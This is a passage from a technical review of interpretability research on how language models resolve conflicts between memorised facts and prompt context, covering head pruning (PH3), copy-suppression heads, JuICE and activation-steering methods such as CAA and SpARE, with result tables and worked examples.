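Their method, PH3 (Pruning Head via Path Patching), ranks all heads by score and prunes those that most hinder the desired source. They chose the share of heads to prune from six values between 1% and 15%, using 200 development questions, and 5% usually worked well. In GPT-2 XL that is 60 of 1,200 heads, a much broader change than scaling head 15.7.

Jin and colleagues tested PH3 on eight models from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. They scored the heads only on questions about world capitals, then applied the same pruning to four other question sets. One set rewrites the false statement about a capital as a longer document. The others ask for a place's official language, the country a city is in, and a country's continent. All five sets include only questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't given a false statement.

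The table shows percentages of all replies, averaged across models. The memory column gives the share of remembered answers before and after pruning context heads. The other columns give the share of answers that follow the context for the unchanged model, a prompt that tells the model to rely on the context, CAD, and PH3 with and without that prompt.

| Test set | Memory use, before → after PH3 | Context use, unchanged | Prompt | CAD | PH3 | PH3 and prompt |
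|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 49.7 → 93.7 | 50.3 | 85.3 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 98.4 |
| Capitals, as documents | 62.3 → 88.2 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 69.2 | 80.6 |
| Official language | 27.2 → 71.2 | 72.7 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| Country | 37.5 → 54.7 | 62.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 95.6 |
| Continent | 28.4 → 54.9 | 71.5 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 92.8 |

The gains of 44.0 points for memory and 38.5 for context are for world capitals, the set on which Jin and colleagues found the heads. The gains on other sets are smaller, except the memory gain on official languages. PH3 beats CAD only on the two sets about capitals. CAD does better on the other three by 2 to 7 points, and it doesn't require finding any heads. Combining PH3 with the prompt gives the best average on every set.

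PH3 has a clearer advantage in strengthening memory, which CAD cannot do at the usual settings. On world capitals, a prompt telling the models to use their memory and ignore the context lowered the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 20.8%, probably because models without instruction training often fail to follow such requests. PH3 raised the share to 93.7%. Yu and colleagues gained seven points by scaling up a single memory head. PH3's larger gain may come from pruning the competing heads, or simply from acting on many more heads.

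The averages hide some uneven cells.

- In OPT-1.3B, pruning to increase the use of context on the continent questions cut it from 80.8% to 44.1%. Remembered answers were at 1.6%, so more than half the replies gave neither answer.
- In Pythia-12B, the same kind of pruning lowered context use on the document version from 35.4% to 33.3%.
- In Pythia-6.9B, pruning for memory on the country questions raised it by only half a point, from 41.3% to 41.8%. In LLaMA2-13B, memory use on continents rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%.
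- In OPT-2.7B, pruning for memory on the document version appears to have cut memory use from 46.6% to 2.8%, yet the table marks this as the best result. Two columns are probably swapped, so the averages above leave that model out of this one cell.

Jin and colleagues tested PH3 on five datasets that all ask about places, the same subject as Yu's geographical head. Their conclusion that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads therefore goes beyond their tests. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* later found that the heads PH3 identifies transfer only to closely related kinds of fact.

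The test closest to practical use covered 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. The score was recall, the share of replies that gave the correct answer.

| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | CAD | PH3 | PH3 and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-J | 54.8 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
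| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

The reported average gain of 6.2 points matches the result of combining PH3 with the prompt on these three models. PH3 alone gains 4.8 points and the prompt alone 2.4. The PH3 figures are for pruning 3% of the heads. At 5%, the usual choice for conflicts, PH3's gain falls to 2.6 points. The gains are modest, but the passages here are real and mostly unaltered, and CAD gained nothing on average.

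### Heads that copy wrong labels

Capitals are an unusually simple test, with one short right answer and one short wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied a different conflict by giving a model up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with the labels consistently swapped so that every example was wrong. The model could often classify a new item correctly, but it tended to imitate the wrong labels. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, averaged 65.5% accuracy over 14 datasets with correct labels and 37.4% with swapped ones.

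Under the logit lens, the two conditions had similar accuracy in early layers and then diverged, between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on nearly all datasets. Pruning all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels to 47.6%, whereas removing the late feed-forward blocks raised it only to 38.0%. So the late heads cause most of the late layers' harm to accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues suspected heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. They scored each head on a toy task of sorting words like "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. The score was the head's attention to the labels of same-class examples, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, also raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, measured by direct logit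 attribution, compared with an average of −0.04 for sets of five random heads.

Setting the outputs of these five heads to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels, averaged over the 14 real datasets. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the labels were correct. Doing the same to five random heads barely helped. None of the real datasets were used to choose the heads, so this is better evidence for premise 3 than PH3's transfer from one geographical question to another.

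The benefit depends on the kind of error, though. When only half the labels were wrong, the gap shrank by 15.1% on average, and on SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it widened by about 20%. Halawi and colleagues note that zero may be far from a head's usual output, so zeroing can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the information the head carries. Replacing the output with its average would reduce this problem. The search may also have missed heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which used path patching on a related task, identified two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples.

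### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tested whether similar heads exist in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues gave the models a false sentence, such as one about Lionel Messi playing basketball, and ranked heads by how much a small change in each head's output would shift the logit gap between the true answer and the false one. They then amplified the top five heads of each kind, replaced their outputs with the average, or set them to zero.

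Removing five context heads lowered the share of answers that followed the false sentence by 83 points in the base Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Removing five random late heads changed almost nothing. Removing five memory heads raised the share by only 4 to 25 points. In Pythia-1.4b, by contrast, the memory head had a larger effect than the context head. The increases may have been small partly because the three base models already followed the false sentence 65–87% of the time, which limited how far the share could rise.

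The effect was in the predicted direction for all 36 combinations of model and intervention. This is weaker evidence than 36 separate tests would give, because zeroing a head and replacing it with its average are nearly the same test. As a cross-check, Pandere and colleagues ran path patching on 20 heads per model. The two rankings agreed in every model, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.85, but no single correlation was statistically significant.

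Instruction tuning lowered the share of answers that followed the false sentence to 22–37% but left most of the important heads in place. The top heads of a base model and its tuned version had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set. A head found in a base model is therefore a reasonable first guess for the tuned one, but removing it has less effect there because the tuned model already follows one-sentence falsehoods less often.

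Sometimes a model memorises two competing answers because its training text contradicted itself. Contrasting the model's outputs with and without a document cannot separate these answers, but intervening on individual heads might. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) selected the 30 heads that contributed most to each of two memorised answers, and found that intervening on these heads worked better than intervening on whole layers. Conflicts from real training data were harder to control than artificial ones.

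Another difficulty is that many heads may be involved. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned redundant heads in three models and cut their word-for-word reproduction of training text by 44–94%. Different selections of heads had this effect, which suggests that memorised text is spread over many heads. Reciting a passage differs from recalling a fact, but if facts are also spread over many heads, a strong effect from pruning one set doesn't show that the memory was in those heads.

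Heads can also be used to detect the relevant part of a prompt. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies long prompts, where the right passage is present but the model loses track of it. In a task that requires following a path through a list of links, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the prompt grew. The retrieval heads, 1–2% of all heads, still ranked the right link among their top 5% at most steps, although they gave it less attention.

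DySCO uses this signal at every new token. It averages the attention of the retrieval heads, picks the words in the prompt that together receive at least 95% of it, and adds a constant to their attention scores in all heads before the softmax. If the constant doubles a passage's weight relative to the rest, a passage with 2% of a head's attention rises to about 3.9%. With DySCO, Qwen3-8B's results on two long-document benchmarks were up to 25% better, in relative terms, than with a standard method for extending the context window. The extra pass adds about 60% to the computation for each new token, but only 4–6% to the total when the model reads 128,000 tokens and writes 8,000.

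Ye and colleagues applied retrieval heads that earlier work had found on Natural Questions, unchanged, to every task. Finding the relevant words varies less between subjects than supplying a capital city does, which may explain why these heads transferred when Yu's memory head did not.

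## Whether a head keeps the same role from one input to the next

Premise 3 requires a head to do the same job on a new prompt as on the prompts used to identify it. Direct logit attribution and path patching show which answer a head favours on a given set of prompts, but not why, and the reason determines on which other prompts the head will do the same. For example, a head that stores capitals should help only with prompts about capitals, while a head that discourages repetition should act on any prompt that invites repetition, even if the repeated statement is true.

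### Memory heads that suppress copying

In the redefinition prompts of Ortu and colleagues, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small lower the false answer's logit by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head in the model. When the model is about to name the iPhone's developer, both heads attend mainly to the false answer, "Google", just as the heads that promote it do. They also add less to the true answer than the average head in their layers. The model's two strongest memory heads therefore seem to store little information about who made the iPhone.

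When Ortu and colleagues removed this pair of heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying each head's attention weight on the false word by 5 raised the share from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. These gains are much larger than the one Yu and colleagues got from scaling up a memory head, but the method requires knowing in advance which word in the prompt is false, because it changes the attention weight on that word.

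In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 10.7 mostly performs what they call copy suppression on ordinary text. On the words "All's fair in love and", it does this in three steps.

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which helps the right word, "war".

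To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything else it does. They kept only its output from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the word's own logit. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions. The mechanism doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. The head is useful in ordinary text because simple copying is often wrong, but it also suppresses a right answer that repeats an earlier word.

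Copy suppression also makes the effect of one head depend on others. If a context head stops copying "Google", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the logit of "Google" falls by less than the context head's own contribution. McDougall and colleagues measured this compensation on unfinished sentences about Mary giving milk to John, where three heads copy the missing name, "John". When they removed those three heads, later heads made up part of the loss, and 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the compensation. These two heads also compensate for each other, since removing 10.7 leaves more for 11.10 to suppress. A head's contribution in an unmodified run can therefore be larger than the effect of pruning it.

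### A true statement in the prompt

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether these heads suppress falsehoods or copying in general. They replaced the false word with the true one, so the prompt stated that Apple developed the iPhone, and boosted the same heads' attention to that word. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, this would have made no difference. But GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the attention by 5, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, and its wrong replies were mostly "the" or "also".

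Some invented logits for the Poland prompt illustrate this. Suppose copying adds 9 to the city in the statement, memory adds 4 to Warsaw, a suppression head subtracts 2 from the city in the statement, and the word "the" has a logit of 3.5. With the false statement, London gets 9 − 2 = 7 and Warsaw gets 4. Multiplying the head's effect by 5 lowers London to −1, so the model outputs Warsaw. With the true statement, Warsaw gets 9 + 4 − 2 = 11, but the same multiplication lowers it to 3, which is below 3.5, so the model outputs "the".

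The test prompts also overstated how well the heads bring out facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the true answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Campregher and colleagues separated these prompts from the rest and found that, at a factor of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of them and on 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing the false word may often just let the model copy a different word from the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, only 29% of the prompts contained the answer, and on the rest the boost raised true answers from about 30% to about 40%. This smaller gain probably does come from memory.

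Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the test set without the failures, and the main result held. Boosting the two heads raised true answers from 5% to 45%.

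### Other wordings, subjects and models

Rewording the prompt changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Campregher and colleagues wrote the false statement and the sentence to complete in three patterns each, one of which begins "Consider" and then refers to the subject as "it". Boosting the heads by a factor of 5 raised the number of true answers in all nine combinations. With the best factor for each combination, the share of true answers ranged from 33% to 77%. Boosting randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect at factors up to 10.

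Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small then gave the true answer 50% of the time without any intervention, about as often as it had with boosted heads on the original wording. Boosting the heads as well raised this to 64%, but it also raised the number of replies that gave neither answer to more than 1,300 out of 4,329.

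Subject matter affects the heads more directly. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that heads 18.10 and 24.5 favour the prompt's answer for some categories of answer and the true answer for others. Head 24.5 favours the prompt's answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect across the dataset is close to zero, so a search that averages over mixed questions would miss it. The main heads in GPT-2 small varied in strength between categories, but none changed which answer it favoured. This may mean that heads specialise more in larger models, but comparing two models from different families isn't enough to establish that.

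In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one strong context head and no small group of strong memory heads. Switching off the context head, or boosting the two best memory heads by a factor of 5, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The logit lens may have missed the important heads, since about half of the two answers' final logits appeared in the last layer. Alternatively, newer models may spread this work over more heads, which would leave fewer good targets for pruning.

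### One false sentence or a whole paragraph

In all these experiments, the false claim is a single sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong compared one-sentence claims with a coherent paragraph that repeats the false claim and adds plausible detail, for example that travellers admire Beijing as the heart of France. They removed individual heads from Gemma 2B and measured how much the probability of the context's answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal increased that probability most under one-sentence conflicts.

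| Head removed | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing two of the four heads has opposite effects on different prompts. For example, removing head 9.3 helps the context's answer when the prompt has one false sentence and hurts it when the prompt has a false paragraph. The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context would normally be called a memory head. The choice of label doesn't affect the finding.

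Whole attention blocks are just as inconsistent. Li, Chen and Tong removed the blocks one at a time, and only 6 of the 26 raised the probability of the true answer on all three of clean prompts, one-sentence conflicts and paragraph conflicts. A search that uses only one kind of conflict can therefore easily select heads that are harmful on another.

Combining heads causes a second problem, because the gains from removing each one don't always add up. Li, Chen and Tong took heads whose individual removal made the true answer more probable under paragraph conflicts, and removed several at once. The probability of the true answer was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 with the best head removed, 0.24 with the top three removed and 0.14 with the top ten removed. Later heads read what earlier heads write to the residual stream, so removing an early head can change what a later one does. The compensation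 that McDougall and colleagues measured is one example.

### Running the model twice

Their remedy, JuICE (Just Run Twice), selects heads once, in the first four steps below, and then runs the model twice on every new prompt.

1. Take a few questions (four in the main tests) and write each one as a clean prompt, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph.
2. Scale each head up and down, one head at a time, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes, separately for each kind of prompt.
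3. Keep a head for scaling up only if scaling it up has no negative total effect on any kind of prompt, and apply the same rule to scaling down.
4. Rank the remaining heads by their total effect and keep the top five of each type, or the top ten in larger models.
5. Run the new prompt through the unmodified model and save the outputs of the selected heads.
6. Run the prompt again and add a scaled copy of each saved output to the head's new output. The scale is positive for heads in the first group and negative for those in the second.

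JuICE uses a validation set to choose its two scales. The third step addresses heads whose role changes from one input to the next, and the last two address heads that interfere with one another. JuICE always adds or subtracts what a head output before any changes, whereas a single-run method would multiply what the head outputs after the earlier changes.

Li, Chen and Tong use a toy model to explain why this matters. It has two layers with one head each, and it learns both to recall stored facts and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. On the text "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", the first head marks "London" as a word that followed "is". At the final "is", the second head attends both to the marked word and to "Poland". It outputs a marked word as it stands, and for a country it outputs the stored capital. The same head therefore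 supplies both answers. If C₁ and C₂ are its attention scores for the marked word and for the country, and C₃ and C₄ are the strengths with which it outputs the two answers, memory wins when

e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

The exponentials come from the softmax that turns attention scores into weights.

Suppose the second head puts eight-ninths of its attention on "London" and one-ninth on "Poland", adding 8 to London's logit and 1 to Warsaw's. Removing either head alone lowers London's logit, so a search labels both as context heads. Pruning both in a single run leaves the two cities tied at 0. If only the first head were pruned, the second could no longer attend to "London". Nearly all its attention would move to "Poland", and it would add about 9 to Warsaw's logit.

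With a scale of −1, JuICE subtracts each head's saved output from its new one. The first head's output cancels out, as if the head had been pruned. The second head now adds 9 to Warsaw, and subtracting its saved output takes 8 from London and 1 from Warsaw. Warsaw ends at 8 and London at −8.

The proof covers an idealised network, so it shows that a single run can fail, but not that Gemma's heads fail this way. The evidence on real models comes from a comparison with a single-run version of JuICE.

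### What JuICE achieves

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. All the methods chose their heads using only facts about capitals. PH3, the pruning method of Jin and colleagues, used 200 examples, and both versions of JuICE used four.

| Model | Method | Clean prompt | False sentence | False paragraph |
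|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| | JuICE, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| | PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| | JuICE, one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unmodified | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| | PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
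| | JuICE, one run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| | JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

The second run adds 7 to 21 points under conflict in these models. JuICE also transfers from capitals to the other five kinds of fact much more reliably than PH3 does. In Gemma, PH3 lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 17 points, and accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. In the other five models Li, Chen and Tong tested, PH3 changed clean accuracy by two points or less, but on false paragraphs it trailed JuICE in all six models.

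In most models, JuICE improves accuracy on clean prompts little or not at all. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but nearly all of that came from prompts about book authors, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 86.5%. The method is also somewhat sensitive to wording. When Li, Chen and Tong added openings such as "It's crucial to know that" without changing the procedure, accuracy on one-sentence conflicts fell from 75.3% to 64.5% in Gemma and from 84.2% to 70.8% in Llama 3 8B. The unmodified models scored only 2% on the same prompts.

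JuICE can also strengthen the context, though it transfers less well in that direction. Li, Chen and Tong chose the heads using proverbs with an altered last word. In Gemma, JuICE raised the share of correct endings on these proverbs from 26.5% to 74.6%. On NQ-Swap, it raised the score from 38.7% to 58.4%, while CAD reached 56.9% without any search for heads. In OLMo 7B, Phi-2 and StableLM 2, CAD beat JuICE on NQ-Swap by 11 to 24 points.

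*Where Knowledge Collides* tests JuICE independently. The experimenters scaled up the 30 heads behind one of two memorised answers and counted how often the model switched to it. Across four models, JuICE succeeded in 84–99% of cases on invented people with two different universities or employers, and in 48–78% on real facts. On real facts, more of the selected heads supported both answers at once, and excluding those heads raised or maintained the success rate in every model.

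In that study, the heads were specific to each question. The experimenters looked for shared heads, meaning those that ranked among the top 30 in at least half of all cases, and replaced their outputs with those from a second model that had never seen the contradictions. On real facts, this changed the answer in only 3–29% of cases, compared with 35–61% when they patched the heads selected for each question. Their method for finding shared heads was fairly coarse, but the result is evidence that no fixed set of heads settles every conflict.

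### Untested conditions

The clean prompts in the JuICE experiments contain only an unfinished sentence, such as one about the capital of France, so they can't show what happens when the context is true. Campregher and colleagues found that boosted heads do harm in that case. Llama 3 8B scores about 84% with JuICE whether the prompt contains a false sentence, a false paragraph or neither, so the method seems to make the model's answers nearly independent of the context. If a user reported the 2026 World Cup result, the model might well still name the previous champions.

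Li, Chen and Tong also leave partly relevant contexts to future work. Each of their paragraphs repeats one false claim, whereas a search engine may return several long pages, one correct, one outdated and the rest irrelevant. They tested JuICE only on six base models, so its effect on instruction-tuned models is also unknown.

Longer contexts could well change which heads matter. Fouilhé and colleagues placed unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, adding 128 tokens of this text raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered that share by up to 39 points in the Ministral family and by up to 28 points in Qwen3. Fouilhé and colleagues did not intervene on any heads, so whether heads keep the same role under such padding remains to be tested.

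## Adding steering vectors to activations

An attention head can favour the context on one kind of prompt and memory on another. Activation addition avoids the search for reliable heads by working on the residual stream itself. It adds a steering vector at one layer and lets the later layers run as usual:

x′ = x + c × v

Here x is the residual stream at one token position, v the steering vector and c the steering coefficient. A positive c pushes the model towards the behaviour that v represents, and a negative c pushes it away. To obtain v, an experimenter runs the model on a prompt that shows the behaviour and on one that does not, records the activations at the same layer, and subtracts the second set from the first.

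In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, ActAdd, adds the difference between the two prompts' activations at a few token positions. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). For N pairs, contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses

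v = (1/N) Σ [x(positive prompt) − x(negative prompt)]

so that differences unrelated to the behaviour tend to cancel. Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023, targets truthfulness. As Turner and colleagues describe it, the method trains linear classifiers to find attention heads whose outputs differ between true and false statements, and steers only those heads, at every token position.

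### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream after some middle layer consists of just two numbers, a source value and a country value. If the source value is positive, the later layers recall the stored capital, and if it is negative, they copy the capital from the prompt. The country value identifies the country in the question.

In one contrast pair, the run that follows memory ends at (6, 1) and the run that follows the context ends at (1, 3), so the difference is (5, −2). In another pair, the runs end at (4, 5) and (−1, 1), so the difference is (5, 4). The CAA vector is the average of the two differences, (5, 1). ActAdd with only the first pair would use (5, −2), which disturbs the country value twice as much.

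The Poland prompt ends at (−2, 4), so the model outputs London. Adding the CAA vector with c = 1 moves it to (3, 5), and the model outputs Warsaw. A prompt that falsely gives Lyon as the capital of France ends at (−2, −4). The same vector moves it to (3, −3), and the model outputs Paris.

A large coefficient can remove most of the difference between prompts. Many newer models rescale the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward block, so the later layers respond mainly to its direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that vector addition then amounts to a rotation towards v. Before steering, the Poland and France prompts point 127° apart. At c = 1 the angle is still 104°, but at c = 10 the prompts lie at (48, 14) and (48, 6), only 9° apart, and the later layers can barely distinguish the two countries. The paper also notes that the stream gets longer from layer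 to layer, so a coefficient that suits one layer may be far too weak or too strong in another.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As the coefficient increased, the intended trait became stronger up to a low or moderate value and then weakened, while the text became less coherent throughout.

### Strengthening a source or pushing words

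The vector in the example counts as rebalancing because it brings out a different stored answer for each question. A vector also adds directly to the logits of certain tokens, by roughly the same amount on every prompt. A vector that merely boosted "Warsaw" would change the answer from "London" to "Warsaw" on the Poland prompt, but the model would also answer "Warsaw" for France. Any effect that depends on the question has to come from later layers that respond to the vector.

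The wedding vector of Turner and colleagues seems to work simply by making wedding words more likely. They subtracted the activations of a blank prompt from those of "weddings" and added the result to GPT-2 XL's activations. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding words, up from about 2%, whatever the prompt was about. The tokens that gained the most probability were also mostly wedding words. The vector hardly changed how well the model predicted text on other subjects, but a small boost to a few rare words would have little effect on that.

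Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence for rebalancing in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow an instruction to either ignore the context or use only the context. They then copied attention outputs at the last position between two runs that differed only in this instruction. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source's to the other's. Yet the context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers must have passed on which source to use rather than the answer itself.

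Next, they trained a single direction u at layer 16 to carry this choice. The intervention overwrites the component of the stream along u:

x′ = x − (u·x)u + k × u

with k = 6 for the context and k = −6 for memory. In the two-dimensional example, this would set the source value to a fixed number and leave the country value alone. Unlike plain addition, it changes each prompt by a different amount.

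Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set k by hand. The fine-tuned model then gave both the context's answer and the remembered one on demand for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had not been trained on the task. It also worked in the base model when the prompt included ten worked examples, but the score was 0% without them. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, but each model family needed its own. Steering was less effective when the model had to work out the context's answer than when it could copy it.

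Two further studies suggest that a steering vector draws on information the model already has. In code generation, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that steering towards memory works better on material that models saw often in training, while steering towards the context works better on less familiar material. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) tested a three-way conflict between the original weights, added fine-tuned weights and the prompt. Vectors derived from the added weights and from the prompt each strengthened the answer from their own source. The experiments left out the last three layers because adding vectors there severely disrupted the output, which would be expected if later layers need to process the vector.

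### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A difference between two sets of activations mixes the choice of source with topic, wording and much else. Sparse autoencoders are one way to pull these apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b

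Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalises non-zero entries, so each direction fᵢ, called a feature, tends to represent one recognisable thing. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B have about 131,000 features per layer.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, built a method called SpARE on such features.

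1. Run the model on questions with a conflicting passage and sort the runs by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.
2. Pass the activation at the last prompt position through the autoencoder and rank the features by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's value reveals about the choice of source.
3. Keep the top features. Label each one as a context feature or a memory feature, depending on the group in which it is more active, and record its average in that group.
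4. To steer a new prompt towards memory, subtract what is present of the context features, up to their averages, and raise the memory features up to theirs.
5. Multiply the combined change by a coefficient and add it to the residual stream.

Suppose a context feature has the value 3 on a prompt and an average of 5, while a memory feature has the value 1 and an average of 4. SpARE removes 3 from the context feature and adds 3 to the memory feature. On a prompt where the features are already at 0 and 4, it changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues found this adjustment essential, since applying the same change to every prompt gave results close to those of the unmodified model. Adding the wanted features without removing the others did worse than no steering, and removing the unwanted features without adding the wanted ones left the model giving neither the answer from the context nor the one from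 memory.

The SpARE paper compares SpARE with other methods on NQ-Swap and on Macnoise, another question set with altered passages. The table shows exact match averaged over Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Context-aware decoding (CAD) can move a model's answers towards its memory only with a negative contrast strength.

| Direction and test set | Unmodified | ActAdd | CAD | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
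| Towards memory, NQ-Swap | 25.1 | 32.3 | 35.4 | 45.1 |
| Towards memory, Macnoise | 19.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| Towards context, NQ-Swap | 43.4 | 48.8 | 61.1 | 73.6 |
| Towards context, Macnoise | 63.7 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 89.2 |

SpARE beat CAD by 10 to 18 points in three comparisons and by 3 points in the fourth. All the methods were worse at moving answers from the context to memory than from memory to the context. SpARE worked best in the middle layers, where a linear classifier also detected conflicts between a passage and the model's memory most accurately.

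Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts where the model had ignored the passage, the cases CAD should fix. CAD changed 8–17% of the answers to match the passage, depending on the model and test set, and SpARE changed 43–70%. They also found that SpARE changes more features than it needs to. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, some single features switched more answers than SpARE's whole set. Their own method keeps only features that many other steering features activate, eight in all for Gemma. It changed 51–79% of answers and did less harm on passages that contained no conflict.

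They also found that adding one of the strongest features made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. In this case, the vector strengthened the route by which the context reaches the output, which is rebalancing in the strict sense.

The approach requires suitable trained autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues found none that covered consecutive layers in models with 70 billion or more parameters. On AxBench, a broader steering benchmark, simple baselines such as prompting beat sparse autoencoders.

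### One direction for many conflicts

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, built a steering vector without autoencoders. They ran the model on each question alone and then with a false passage, and averaged the activations at the last position separately for each version. They chose the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, and used the difference between them as the vector. Adding it makes the model favour its memory, and subtracting it makes the model favour the context.

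On NQ-Swap, this raised memory answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2 9B. Steering in the other direction raised Llama's context answers only from 49.4% to 55.5%. Across four instruction-tuned models, two test sets and both directions, the single vector beat SpARE in 12 of 16 comparisons. The difference was usually a few points. Vectors built from randomly divided prompts had almost no effect.

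Lou and colleagues then applied the NQ-Swap vector to other tests without refitting it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of memory answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on the conflicts that Li, Chen and Tong had used for JuICE. It rose only from 35.7% to 38.9% on COUNTERFACT, the dataset on which Yu's memory head had failed. Subtracting the vector helped on tasks with long or complicated prompts. The same model's score rose from 62% to 82% on a retrieval test that rewards following deliberately false documents, and by 0.4 to 4.7 points on six other benchmarks covering retrieval, long conversations and instruction following.

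The vector might encode little more than the presence of a passage. To test this, Lou and colleagues also built vectors from passages that agreed with the right answer and from irrelevant ones. Both were close to the original vector, with cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899 (1 means the same direction). On the JuICE conflicts, the conflict vector raised memory answers by 71 points, the agreeing-passage vector by 57 and the irrelevant-passage vector by 58. A large part of the shift towards memory therefore seems to come from discounting any passage, true or false. The vectors differed more when steering towards the passage, where the conflict vector gained 14.8 points on the same test, compared with 2.7 for the agreeing-passage vector and 1.5 for the irrelevant-passage vector.

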